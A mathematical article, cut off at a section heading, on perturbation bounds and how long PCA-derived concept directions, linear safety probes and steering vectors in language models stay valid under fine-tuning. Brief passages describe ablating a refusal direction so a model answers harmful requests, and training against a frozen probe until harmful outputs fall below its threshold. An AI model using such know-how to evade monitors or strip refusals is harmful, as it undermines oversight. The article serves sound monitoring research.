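# Singular-subspace perturbation bounds and how long PCA directions stay valid under fine-tuning

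## PCA directions in a language model and what it means for one to stay valid

Singular-subspace perturbation bounds are theorems that limit how far the main directions of a matrix can turn when the matrix changes. The best known are Wedin's theorem and the Davis-Kahan theorem. Both bounds depend on the size of the change and on a gap, which is between singular values in Wedin's theorem and between eigenvalues in Davis-Kahan.

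The bounds matter for interpretability research on language models, which studies what happens inside them. Researchers often represent a concept, such as harmfulness or refusal, as a direction in the space of a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They use the direction to monitor the model or change its behaviour, but the model's developer keeps training it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, studied four base models, each of which had at least two successors within months. For each release, anyone monitoring such a family can either collect labelled prompts, record activations and fit a new direction, or keep the old direction and risk that it no longer works.

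### The residual stream and the activation matrix

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds one vector of d numbers per token. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, a view that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer adds to the stream. In simplified notation,

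hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ,

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, aₗ is the output of the layer's attention module, which moves information between token positions, and mₗ is the output of its multilayer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, unrolling this equation shows that the stream at any layer is the input embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. So a change to the weights of an early layer can alter the stream at every later one.

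To build an activation matrix H, a researcher runs n prompts through the model and records one vector per prompt at a chosen layer. H has n rows, one per prompt, and d columns, one per coordinate. The rule for choosing which token supplies the vector varies. *Representation Engineering* (2023), an early and influential work on concept directions, takes the last token by default, while Tsatsos averages the last eight. The matrices are wide, with d equal to 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. Comparing an earlier model with a later one only makes sense if the prompts, the layer and the token rule stay the same. The displacement, E, is then the later matrix minus the earlier one.

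### How PCA turns the matrix into directions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the rows of a matrix vary most. Barez and colleagues trace its use on neural networks to Elman, who in 1991 applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as the network processed a sentence word by word.

A toy model with d = 2 is enough to show the procedure. The example uses four prompts, one harmful and one harmless on each of two topics, chemistry and computing.

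| Prompt | Raw activation | Centred activation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, harmful | (17, 21) | (5, 10) |
| Chemistry, harmless | (23, 13) | (11, 2) |
| Computing, harmful | (1, 9) | (−11, −2) |
| Computing, harmless | (7, 1) | (−5, −10) |

Centring means subtracting the column means, here (12, 11), from every row. Without it, the leading direction of this matrix would be about (0.75, 0.66). This is within roughly one degree of the mean activation, so it would mostly describe where the points are located.

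The singular value decomposition (SVD) factors the centred matrix as H = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V, called the right singular vectors, are the PCA directions. (Barez and colleagues store prompts as columns, so their PCA directions are the columns of U.) The diagonal of Σ holds the singular values in descending order. For the toy matrix they are σ₁ = 20, with direction (0.8, 0.6), and σ₂ = 10, with direction (−0.6, 0.8). Variance is proportional to the square of the singular value, so the first direction accounts for 400/(400 + 100), or 80 per cent, of the variance. The gap is the last singular value kept minus the first one dropped, so a researcher who keeps only the first direction has a gap of 20 − 10 = 10.

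Projecting the rows onto the first direction gives 10, 10, −10, −10, which separates chemistry from computing. Projecting them onto the second gives 5, −5, 5, −5, which separates harmful from harmless. Topic comes first because PCA uses no labels and topic varies more than harm in this example.

### Three recipes for a concept direction

The recipe just shown is PCA of pooled activations, which puts the vectors for all prompts into one matrix and takes the leading direction. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026), a benchmark of methods for altering model behaviour, includes it as one of its five methods. PCA does not distinguish v from −v, so *SteeringSafety* uses the labels afterwards to choose the sign, flipping the direction if the positive examples mostly score lower than the negative ones.

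*Representation Engineering* popularised a different input for PCA, the differences between activations on contrasting prompts. To find a direction for honesty, for example, one runs the model on the same material under an instruction to be honest and under a contrasting one, subtracts one activation from the other, and applies PCA to the differences. Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. For behaviours like honesty, the method also multiplies every second difference by −1 so that centring doesn't remove the direction they share. In the toy data, harmful minus harmless is (−6, 8) for both chemistry and computing, so centring these two rows would reduce both to zero. With alternating signs, the rows become (−6, 8) and (6, −8), their mean is zero, and PCA returns the harm direction. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) avoid the same problem in their steering toolkit, EasySteer, with a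 variant that subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members.

The difference-in-means direction, which doesn't require PCA, is the mean activation on one class of prompts minus the mean on the other, scaled to length one. In the toy example, the class means are (−3, 4) and (3, −4), so the direction is (−0.6, 0.8). This is the same direction that PCA of paired differences gives, and it is perpendicular to the one from pooled PCA.

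Pooled PCA and PCA of differences produce singular vectors of different matrices, so each has its own singular-value gap and its own displacement. A difference in means is computed from averages, so how far it turns depends on how much the class means move relative to the distance between them, not on a gap between singular values. A bound for one method therefore does not apply to another, even when both directions have the same name.

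### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's activations. It computes a score w·h + b, where h is the activation vector, w a learned direction and b an offset, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. A difference-in-means direction can also serve as w. Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. They also combined a probe with a language-model classifier that handles only the uncertain cases. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone and used the language model less than 10 per cent of the time. A common measure of a detector is the AUC, the chance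 that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the toy data, the first PCA direction has an AUC of 0.5 as a detector of harm, and the second has an AUC of 1. A high AUC establishes that the information is present in the activations, but as Barez and colleagues stress, the model may not use it.

Steering means changing the activations while the model runs. The simplest form replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength and the sign. Directional ablation instead subtracts h's component along v. The standard example is removing the refusal direction, which often makes a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise decline. To choose α, Siu and colleagues try whole-number values from −3 to 3, and in their standard setting they discard any choice that shifts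 the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Steering is also a causal test of whether moving along the direction changes what the model does.

### The kinds of further training

Supervised fine-tuning continues training a model on prompts paired with desired responses. Developers call this instruction tuning when the goal is to make the model follow instructions. Full fine-tuning may update every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed. For each chosen weight matrix, it learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices and therefore has low rank.

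Preference training uses comparisons between responses, either directly or through a reward model trained to predict which response people prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training makes those that receive more reward more likely. Many current recipes use GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study by supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

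These procedures can move activations by very different amounts, so it is safer to measure the displacement than to infer it from the training method. Tsatsos compared each prompt's activation before and after training and found cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 under distillation, where 1 means an unchanged direction. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints available for the same base models changed so little, with cosines of 0.9998 or above, that Tsatsos left them out of the main study. But reinforcement learning is not always harmless to old directions. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through GRPO on a coding reward, and the score of a probe fitted on the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714.

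### Three senses of "valid"

Suppose a researcher fits a direction on a model and freezes it, and the developer then trains the model further. Calling the direction "still valid" might mean that refitting it on the later model with the same method gives nearly the same direction, as measured by the angle between the two, ignoring sign. Both sets of activations must be in the same coordinates. Tsatsos, for instance, divides both by the base model's standard deviations before comparing.

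The claim might also mean that a frozen probe still detects its concept in the later model's activations. A refitted probe is the natural comparison, because the concept may be harder for any linear method to detect in the later model. In the GRPO experiment, the refitted probe also declined, from 0.864 to 0.792, so refitting would have recovered about half of the frozen probe's loss.

Or the claim might mean that the direction still steers the later model, so that adding or removing it changes the same behaviour as before.

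A probe can keep working after the direction it was fitted to has turned. Tsatsos found that distillation and instruction tuning turned the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 17 to 35 degrees, while the AUC of the frozen probes changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set. If the line between two class means turns by 35 degrees and keeps its length, cos 35°, or 82 per cent, of the separation still lies along the old direction. That can be enough for a detector if the classes are no more spread out along the old direction than before.

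A detector can also fail even though the direction it uses stays the same. Suppose every activation in the toy example shifts by 12 units against the harm direction. Centring removes the shift, so the centred displacement is zero and the PCA directions don't change. The AUC stays at 1 because the ranking of prompts is the same. But the harmful prompts' scores fall from 5 to −7, so a probe with its threshold at zero flags none of them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar effect in practice. Fine-tuning against a frozen probe lowered its scores on both harmful and benign completions until the average harmful one crossed the decision boundary, although the two classes remained separable.

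Steering needs its own test because a direction found before fine-tuning could still sort prompts correctly after the later layers have stopped responding to it. *Representation Engineering* warned that what works for reading a representation may not work for controlling it.

The perturbation bounds apply only to the angle, and a large angle need not mean that training has reorganised the model, because the refitted direction has its own fitting error. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) illustrates how large this problem can be by comparing truth probes across prompts that gave a model different instructions. For pairs of instructions that produced nearly equal rates of deception, the AUCs of refitted probes differed by a median of 0.335, compared with 0.025 for a single frozen direction.

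To use the bound to decide in advance when to refit, a researcher needs both the gap and the size of the change, ‖E‖. The gap can be computed before any further training starts. Together with a chosen limit on the angle, it gives a tolerated displacement, the largest ‖E‖ for which the bound keeps the angle below that limit. The actual displacement is harder to get, because measuring it exactly requires running the prompts through the later model. Once that is done, the researcher can immediately refit a pooled PCA direction, with no new labels except perhaps to fix its sign. For pooled PCA, then, the bound saves work only if a usable estimate of ‖E‖ can be obtained with less work, for example from the weight update. Refitting probes and steering vectors takes labels and behavioural tests, so a warning based on the angle would be more useful for them, provided that the angle is related to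 whether they still work.

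## What the Wedin and Davis-Kahan theorems guarantee

Let H be the earlier model's activation matrix and H̃ = H + E the later model's. The singular values of H are σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and a tilde marks the matching quantity for H̃. The columns of the d × k matrix V are the first k PCA directions of the earlier model, and refitting on the later model gives Ṽ. Both theorems bound the angle between the subspaces spanned by the columns of V and Ṽ.

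### Measuring the turn and the displacement

When k = 1, the angle is the ordinary one between two lines, and cos θ = |vᵀṽ|. When k > 1, subtracting Ṽ from V doesn't measure the distance between the subspaces. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), a survey, points out that V and Ṽ can differ even when the two subspaces coincide. For example, infinitely many pairs of perpendicular unit vectors span the same plane.

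Principal angles avoid this problem. The k × k matrix VᵀṼ has singular values between 0 and 1, and their arccosines are the k principal angles. If all of them are zero, the subspaces coincide. From here on θ stands for the largest one. No vector in the old subspace makes a larger angle with the new subspace than θ. Its sine has a second formula,

sin θ = ‖Ṽ⊥ᵀV‖,

where the columns of Ṽ⊥ are the directions that the refit discards. So sin θ measures how much of the old subspace has leaked into the part of the space that PCA on the later model would throw away.

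The double bars denote the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. It never exceeds the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and it can be much smaller. If E stretches r perpendicular directions by the same factor and sends every direction perpendicular to them to zero, its Frobenius norm is √r times its operator norm.

### Singular values are stable, but directions need a gap

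Weyl's inequality limits how far the singular values can move:

|σ̃ᵢ − σᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i.

The same holds for the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. There is no condition on the gap, so a small displacement always causes only a small change in the singular values.

A small perturbation can turn an eigenvector a long way even when the eigenvalues don't change. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives an example from Hsu in which the original matrix is diag(1 + ε, 1 − ε), with leading eigenvector (1, 0). A perturbation with entries no larger than ε turns it into the matrix with 1 on the diagonal and ε off it. The eigenvalues are still 1 + ε and 1 − ε, but the leading eigenvector is now (1, 1)/√2, a turn of 45 degrees however small ε is. The angle doesn't shrink with ε because the gap between the eigenvalues, 2ε, shrinks along with the perturbation.

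### The two theorems and why they hold

Davis and Kahan proved their theorem in 1970 for symmetric matrices. Let M be such a matrix, M̃ = M + E, and let V hold the k leading eigenvectors of M. Then

sin θ ≤ ‖EV‖/δ ≤ ‖E‖/δ,

where δ is the smallest eigenvalue kept from M minus the largest one discarded from M̃. This is a mixed gap, since it takes one eigenvalue from each matrix, and the theorem requires it to be positive. The original result concerns operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, quote an earlier textbook's remark that its "content more than justifies its impenetrability". For ordinary matrices and a single direction, though, the proof takes three steps. Let v be the leading eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue λ, and let w be any eigenvector that the refit discards, with eigenvalue μ.

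1. Because E = M̃ − M, we have wᵀEv = wᵀM̃v − wᵀMv = (μ − λ)wᵀv.
2. The eigenvalues μ and λ differ by at least δ, so |wᵀv| ≤ |wᵀEv|/δ.
3. The discarded eigenvectors, together with ṽ, form a full set of perpendicular axes. Over all discarded w, the squares of wᵀv therefore add up to sin²θ, and the squares of wᵀEv add up to at most ‖Ev‖². So sin θ ≤ ‖Ev‖/δ.

An activation matrix is rectangular, so it has no eigenvectors. In 1972 Wedin, in *Perturbation Bounds in Connection with Singular Value Decomposition*, proved the corresponding bound for singular vectors, with the Davis-Kahan theorem as a special case. It involves the left singular vectors as well. Each left vector uⱼ has one entry per prompt and equals Hvⱼ/σⱼ, so it lists the prompts' scores along vⱼ, scaled to length one. With U for the first k of them, Wedin's theorem is

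sin θ ≤ max(‖EV‖, ‖EᵀU‖)/δ, with δ = σₖ − σ̃ₖ₊₁ > 0.

The proof follows the same idea, but the left and right vectors depend on each other. Take k = 1 and write u and v for the first pair, so that Hv = σ₁u and Hᵀu = σ₁v. For every pair ũⱼ, ṽⱼ that the refit discards,

ũⱼᵀEv = σ̃ⱼ(ṽⱼᵀv) − σ₁(ũⱼᵀu),

ṽⱼᵀEᵀu = σ̃ⱼ(ũⱼᵀu) − σ₁(ṽⱼᵀv).

Let x be the sine of the angle the right vector turns through, and y the sine for the left vector. Combining the equations over all j gives σ₁y ≤ σ̃₂x + ‖Ev‖ and σ₁x ≤ σ̃₂y + ‖Eᵀu‖, because no discarded σ̃ⱼ exceeds σ̃₂. If z is the larger of x and y, then σ₁z ≤ σ̃₂z + max(‖Ev‖, ‖Eᵀu‖). Moving σ̃₂z to the left and dividing by σ₁ − σ̃₂ gives the theorem. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* uses the same steps for general k, with matrices in place of the vectors.

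The residual Ev lists how far each prompt's activation moved along the old direction. The residual Eᵀu is the sum of the prompts' displacement vectors, each weighted by that prompt's score on the old direction. If both residuals are small and δ is not, the direction barely turns, even if ‖E‖ is large.

Wedin's theorem gives a single limit for both the left and right singular vectors because its proof works with the larger of x and y, as *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) notes. PCA directions are the right singular vectors, so the theorem overstates how far they turn if the left vectors turn a lot and the right ones don't. *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* (2020) derives separate bounds for the two sides. In one of its examples, each bound grows with the square root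 of one of the matrix's dimensions, while Wedin's bound grows with the square root of the larger dimension for both sides.

### A bound that needs only the earlier model's gap

The mixed gap contains σ̃ₖ₊₁, which nobody knows before running the later model. Weyl's inequality removes it. Since σ̃ₖ₊₁ is at most σₖ₊₁ + ‖E‖, the mixed gap is at least Δ − ‖E‖, where Δ = σₖ − σₖ₊₁ is the gap of the earlier matrix. Hence, for ‖E‖ < Δ,

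sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/(Δ − ‖E‖).

A sine never exceeds 1, so the inequality is informative only when ‖E‖ < Δ/2. Solving it for ‖E‖ gives the tolerated displacement for a chosen limit θ on the angle:

‖E‖ ≤ Δ sin θ/(1 + sin θ).

The largest tolerable displacement is 0.15Δ for a maximum turn of 10 degrees, Δ/3 for 30 degrees, and 0.41Δ for 45 degrees. In the four-prompt toy example, the gap Δ is 10, so a limit of 30 degrees allows a displacement of up to 3.3.

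The threshold of Δ/2 cannot be raised in a guarantee that uses only ‖E‖ and Δ. In its simplest form, an example from Yu and colleagues changes diag(3, 1) into diag(2 − ε, 2). The gap is 2 and the change has norm 1 + ε, just over half the gap, yet the leading direction turns by 90 degrees because the two directions have swapped order. The same can happen in the toy matrix, where the singular values are 20 for topic and 10 for harm. If training lowers the topic value by 5 and raises the harm value by 5.1, harm becomes the first PCA direction even though ‖E‖ is only 5.1.

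Yu and colleagues also prove a version for symmetric matrices that avoids the mixed gap from the start. For the j-th eigenvector it is

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁),

where all the eigenvalues come from the original matrix. For the leading eigenvector only the gap below it counts, so the bound is 2‖E‖/Δ. Statisticians like this form because it has no side condition on ‖E‖ and they don't need to control the eigenvalues of the perturbed matrix. For the problem here it has less to offer. Both 2‖E‖/Δ and ‖E‖/(Δ − ‖E‖) reach 1 at ‖E‖ = Δ/2, and below that point the version obtained from Weyl's inequality is always the smaller of the two. At ‖E‖ = 0.1Δ it allows 6.4 degrees, compared with 11.5 degrees for the variant.

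Other versions of these bounds have different constants, often because they bound a different quantity. For example, *Spectral Methods for Data Science* simplifies Wedin's bound to 2‖E‖/Δ when ‖E‖ is below about 0.29Δ. This version bounds the distance between the two bases after the best possible rotation, which can be larger than sin θ. Davis and Kahan's paper also contains a bound on sin 2θ that uses only the original gap. But angles of 10 and 80 degrees have the same sin 2θ, so that bound can't distinguish a small turn from a near-complete one without further information.

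Many statistical papers have σₖ in the denominator where this section has σₖ − σₖ₊₁, because they assume a signal of exact rank k, for which σₖ₊₁ is zero. For example, *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (Davison and Ward, 2026) recovers groups in a social network from survey counts and compares the noise with the signal's smallest nonzero singular value. The singular values of an activation matrix rarely drop to zero after σₖ, so substituting σₖ for the gap would make the bound look far tighter than it is.

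If both matrices are known to have a gap of at least γ, the result is simpler. *An exact sin Θ formula for matrix perturbation analysis and its applications* states Wedin's theorem with the larger of two mixed gaps, σₖ − σ̃ₖ₊₁ and σ̃ₖ − σₖ₊₁. These add up to the sum of the old and new gaps, so the larger one is at least γ, and sin θ ≤ ‖E‖/γ. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) apply the version for symmetric matrices to neural networks. They track the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and bound how far it turns at each training step by the size of the change in the Hessian divided by γ. This justifies starting each search for the eigenvector from the previous step's answer, which reduces the work to fewer than about five Hessian-vector products per step. However, the argument assumes that the gap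 never vanishes along the training path. For activations, too, the gap must be measured after training, because the earlier model alone does not determine it.

### A two-by-two example

The smallest example is a 2×2 diagonal matrix with entries a > b, where training adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal positions. Its eigenvalues are positive, so they are also its singular values, and the Wedin and Davis-Kahan theorems give the same bound. The eigenvectors rotate by exactly θ, where tan 2θ = 0.2/(a − b).

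| | diag(10, 9) | diag(10, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ | 1 | 0.1 |
| ‖E‖ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Actual turn | 5.7° | 31.7° |
| Bound from Δ and ‖E‖ | 6.4° | none |
| Bound from the measured mixed gap | 5.7° | 38.2° |

The displacement is the same in both columns. With a gap of 1, the bound exceeds the true angle by less than a degree. The direction turns more than five times as far when the gap is 0.1, and the bound then gives no limit on the angle because the denominator Δ − ‖E‖ is zero.

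As the last row shows, Wedin's theorem still gives a bound of 38 degrees in the second case, because the lower singular value falls from 9.9 to about 9.84 and the mixed gap widens to 0.16. Weyl's inequality doesn't use the singular value after the perturbation, so it can't rule out that the lower value rises to 10 instead.

### Which displacements turn a direction

‖E‖ says nothing about where the displacement points. The first-order expansion, which is accurate when E is small compared with the gap, does include this. For the first right singular vector, before rescaling it to length one,

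ṽ₁ ≈ v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …, with cⱼ = (σ₁ · u₁ᵀEvⱼ + σⱼ · uⱼᵀEv₁)/(σ₁² − σⱼ²).

The formula's error is of order ‖E‖². Okša (2007), in *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors*, derived the formula after finding wrong signs in a standard textbook by Stewart. With a minus between the two terms, it would give a turn of about 0.3 degrees for diag(10, 9) in the example above, instead of the true 5.7.

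We can check the formula against the symmetric case. *A Tutorial on Matrix Perturbation Theory (using compact matrix notation)* (Bamieh, 2020) gives the first-order change of an eigenvector v₁ as a sum of the other eigenvectors vⱼ, each with coefficient vⱼᵀEv₁/(λ₁ − λⱼ). Applying this to HᵀH, with eigenvalues σⱼ² and the first-order change HᵀE + EᵀH in place of E, gives the same cⱼ.

Only two kinds of term turn v₁. The term u₁ᵀEvⱼ is large when prompts that score high on the old direction move along vⱼ and prompts that score low move the other way. The term uⱼᵀEv₁ is large when prompts move along the old direction in proportion to their scores on vⱼ. The formula omits u₁ᵀEv₁, which stretches or shrinks the variation along v₁ without turning it, and every uᵢᵀEvⱼ with i and j both above 1, which only rearranges the other directions among themselves.

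In the toy example, v₁ separates chemistry from computing and v₂ separates harmful from harmless. Each of the four displacements in the table moves every prompt by 1.5 units and has ‖E‖ = 3.

| What training changes | Displacement | Turn of the topic direction |
|---|---|---|
| The two topics move further apart along the topic direction | 3u₁v₁ᵀ | 0° |
| Harmful and harmless prompts move further apart along the harm direction | 3u₂v₂ᵀ | 0° |
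| Harmful prompts move towards chemistry and harmless ones towards computing | 3u₂v₁ᵀ | 5.5° |
| Chemistry prompts move towards harmful and computing ones towards harmless | 3u₁v₂ᵀ | 11.2° |

The first-order formula gives c₂ = 0.1 and c₂ = 0.2 for the last two rows, or 5.7 and 11.3 degrees, close to the exact values. The bound from ‖E‖ and Δ is 3/(10 − 3), or 25 degrees, in all four rows. The residual form correctly limits the turn to zero in the second row, where Ev₁ and Eᵀu₁ are both zero. It doesn't help in the first row, because stretching v₁ adds to the residuals without turning anything.

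The formula also shows that the other directions contribute unequally to the displacement. If the two terms for vⱼ both equal e, then cⱼ simplifies to e/(σ₁ − σⱼ), so each direction has its own gap, whereas Wedin's theorem applies the smallest of these gaps to the entire displacement. The difference is largest for directions along which the earlier activations did not vary, where σⱼ = 0 and cⱼ = u₁ᵀEvⱼ/σ₁. With 200 prompts and d = 4,096, this includes at least 3,897 perpendicular directions. Training that adds variation along them moves the first PCA direction little unless the added variation is large compared with σ₁ or many of these cⱼ terms accumulate.

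The expansion also misses changes in the order of the singular values. In the second row of the table, the singular value for harm rises from 10 to 13. If the same kind of change raised it past 20, harm would become the first PCA direction and the angle would jump from 0 to 90 degrees, even though c₂ stays zero.

### Stable subspaces with unstable vectors inside them

After such a swap, the model still has the same two directions in a different order, so comparing the planes they span would show no rotation. The same distinction between individual directions and their plane holds when two singular values are close.

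In diag(10, 9.9, 1), a displacement of 0.1 between the first two coordinates turns the first direction by 31.7 degrees, as before. But the plane of the first two directions doesn't turn at all, because this displacement only rotates directions within it. The gap below the plane is 9.9 − 1 = 8.9, and no displacement of norm 0.1 could turn the plane by more than 0.1/8.8, about 0.65 degrees.

When two singular values are equal, PCA has no preferred directions within the plane spanned by their singular vectors. Similarly, Bamieh explains that when an eigenvalue is repeated, every basis of the shared subspace consists of eigenvectors, and how a perturbation acts within that subspace determines one basis, however small the perturbation is. PCA software still returns two specific vectors before training and two after, and the old and new vectors may be far apart. The angle between them then reflects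 an arbitrary choice of basis as much as any effect of training.

If the gap below the k-th direction is large, any frozen direction inside the old subspace stays close to the later subspace, so a classifier that uses all k scores can get roughly the same information from the refitted axes. That gap does not guarantee that a label for a single component, such as "the first component is topic", stays correct. For a component in the middle of the list, the gaps on both sides matter, so the bound from Yu and colleagues uses the smaller of the two. If the gap is small, the researcher can increase k to reach a larger one, but the guarantee then applies to a larger subspace and no longer identifies the original direction within it.

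### Using the activations or their covariance

PCA directions are also the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which is HᵀH up to a constant. One could therefore apply Davis-Kahan to HᵀH instead of Wedin's theorem to H. The change in this matrix is

H̃ᵀH̃ − HᵀH = HᵀE + EᵀH + EᵀE,

and its norm is at most (2σ₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖. The relevant gap is σₖ² − σₖ₊₁², which equals Δ(σₖ + σₖ₊₁). Yu and colleagues take this route in their theorem for singular vectors, which has 2σ₁ + ‖E‖ in the numerator and differences of squared singular values in the denominator.

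The covariance bound is looser than Wedin's bound on H by a factor of about 2σ₁/(σₖ + σₖ₊₁) when E is small. For the first direction, this factor is never much more than 2. In the toy example, the covariance bound is informative up to ‖E‖ = 3.5 and Wedin's up to 5.

The loss can be severe for lower components, because σ₁ stays in the numerator no matter how many directions are kept. Suppose σ₁ = 100, σ₅ = 6 and σ₆ = 4, and the researcher keeps five directions. If ‖E‖ = 0.2, Wedin's theorem bounds the sine of the largest angle by 0.2/1.8, so the directions rotate by at most 6.4 degrees. The covariance route allows for a change of up to 40 against a gap of 36 − 16 = 20, so it gives no useful bound. It becomes informative only when ‖E‖ is below 0.05, while Wedin's theorem is informative whenever ‖E‖ is below 1.

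This disadvantage comes from converting ‖E‖ into a change in covariance. Measuring the change in covariance directly can give a much tighter Davis-Kahan bound, because the covariance doesn't depend on which prompt produced which row. Suppose training swaps the activations of the two chemistry prompts in the toy example and leaves the computing prompts alone. The displacement has norm 14.1, so Wedin's bound guarantees nothing. The covariance doesn't change, so Davis-Kahan correctly gives a turn of zero. The harm direction still stops working as a detector, because the harmful chemistry prompt now scores −5 and the harmless one scores 5, which lowers the AUC from 1 to 0.5.

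### What an empty bound does not imply

These theorems guarantee that the angle is small if the displacement is small compared with the gap, but a displacement that is large compared with the gap doesn't always produce a large angle. For example, adding diag(5, 0) to diag(10, 9) is a displacement five times the gap, and the leading direction doesn't move.

A machine learning example shows how large the difference can be without such an artificial construction. *Provable learning of Noisy-or Networks* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2016) studies a model in which m hidden diseases, each present with probability ρ, cause observable symptoms. The paper aims to recover a subspace from a correlation matrix that is approximately a signal plus an error term. The error does not shrink with more patients, because it comes from the model's nonlinearity. Davis-Kahan gives a subspace error bound of order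 ρm, which is vacuous because ρm is the average number of diseases per patient and should be at least about 1.

But the error term is largest along directions where the signal is also large. Arora and colleagues proved a bound that accounts for this. It replaces ‖E‖ with the smallest τ such that, along every direction, E is at most τ times the sum of the signal in that direction and the signal's smallest nonzero eigenvalue. In their probabilistic model, the resulting error is of order ρ, up to logarithmic factors, so the subspace is nearly correct even though the classical bound would allow it to be completely wrong. They also computed τ for a medical diagnosis network with 570 diseases and found that it was below 6.

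The classical bound can therefore be far too pessimistic when the displacement has structure. The same can happen when the displacement is random. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) proves sharper results for random noise where Wedin's bound is loose or vacuous.

By the contrapositive, if a refitted PCA direction has turned by 30 degrees, then ‖E‖ was at least a third of the gap. An alarm that goes off whenever ‖E‖ exceeds the tolerated displacement therefore catches every turn beyond the chosen limit, provided ‖E‖ is not underestimated. But the theorems don't limit how often it goes off for directions that have hardly moved, so the sensible response to an alarm is to measure the angle rather than discard a direction that may not have changed.

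## From a weight update to a change in the activation matrix

Wedin's theorem takes the displacement E as given. Training produces E indirectly. The optimiser changes the weights, and the new weights produce different activations for the same prompts.

### One update, followed through the layers

Let φ be the list of all the model's weights and δφ the change that training makes to them. Write hᵢ(φ) for the activation of prompt i at the chosen layer and token. If the change is small,

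hᵢ(φ + δφ) − hᵢ(φ) ≈ Jᵢ δφ.

Here Jᵢ is the Jacobian, a matrix with one row per coordinate of the activation and one column per weight. Each entry is the rate at which that coordinate changes as that weight changes. *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) uses this formula to convert weight changes into candidate steering vectors. For the bounds, the formula's right-hand side is row i of the displacement before centring.

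To see how the shift builds up, split the model into layers. Layer l, with weights φₗ, adds fₗ(hₗ₋₁; φₗ) to the residual stream. Because attention mixes token positions, hₗ here holds the stream at all of them. To first order,

δhₗ ≈ δhₗ₋₁ + Aₗ δhₗ₋₁ + Bₗ δφₗ,

where Aₗ describes how the layer's output responds to its input and Bₗ how it responds to its weights. Each layer passes on the shift it receives, adds its response to that shift, and adds the effect of its own new weights. Unrolling the recursion up to layer L gives one term per layer:

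δh_L ≈ Σₗ (I + A_L) ⋯ (I + Aₗ₊₁) Bₗ δφₗ.

Taking the chosen token for each prompt and stacking the results as rows gives the uncentred displacement.

The product of factors makes it hard to bound ‖E‖ from the size of the weight changes alone. Suppose each later layer can stretch a shift by up to 10 per cent. In a 32-layer model, a shift from the first layer passes through 31 more layers, so in the worst case it grows to 1.1³¹, or about 19, times its original size. A shift grows that much only if, at every layer, it lies along the direction that layer amplifies most, but a guaranteed bound has to cover that case.

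The first-order formula also becomes less accurate as the update grows. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B by comparing the loss after adding a random perturbation to the weights with the loss after subtracting it. The linear part of the effect dominated at a perturbation scale of about 10⁻⁴, and curvature dominated at larger scales. They also took a single gradient step on true and false statements. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the average activation shift had a cosine of up to 0.58 with a difference-in-means direction for truth, but this alignment collapsed at 10⁻³. Fine-tuning takes many such steps, so the Jacobian from the start of training describes only the early part of training.

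### The shift that all prompts share

Let J̄ be the average of the Jacobians over the prompts. Then

Jᵢ δφ = J̄ δφ + (Jᵢ − J̄) δφ.

The first term is the same for every prompt, so centring removes it, just as it removed the uniform shift in the toy example. The rows of the centred displacement are therefore (Jᵢ − J̄)δφ to first order, and an update can turn PCA directions only to the extent that it shifts different prompts' activations differently. The cancellation doesn't depend on the first-order approximation, because adding any fixed vector to every activation adds the same vector to the mean.

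If a layer computes Wz from an input z, changing its weight matrix W by δW changes the output by δW z. Centring removes the part of this change that is the same for every prompt, δW z̄, where z̄ is the average input. The change in the centred activation matrix is therefore E = Z δWᵀ, where the rows of Z are the centred inputs, so ‖E‖ ≤ ‖Z‖‖δW‖.

If the activations aren't centred, the displacement can look much too large. A shift of length 1 shared by 200 prompts has an operator norm of √200, or about 14, but doesn't turn any PCA direction. The gradient-step experiment measured an average shift of this kind, so it can't show whether any PCA direction turned.

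Centring removes a shift only if it is the same for every prompt in the set. If training shifts the activations of only the harmful prompts, and they make up half the set, centring leaves half the shift on the harmful prompts and half, with the opposite sign, on the harmless ones.

### Wedin's theorem between layers

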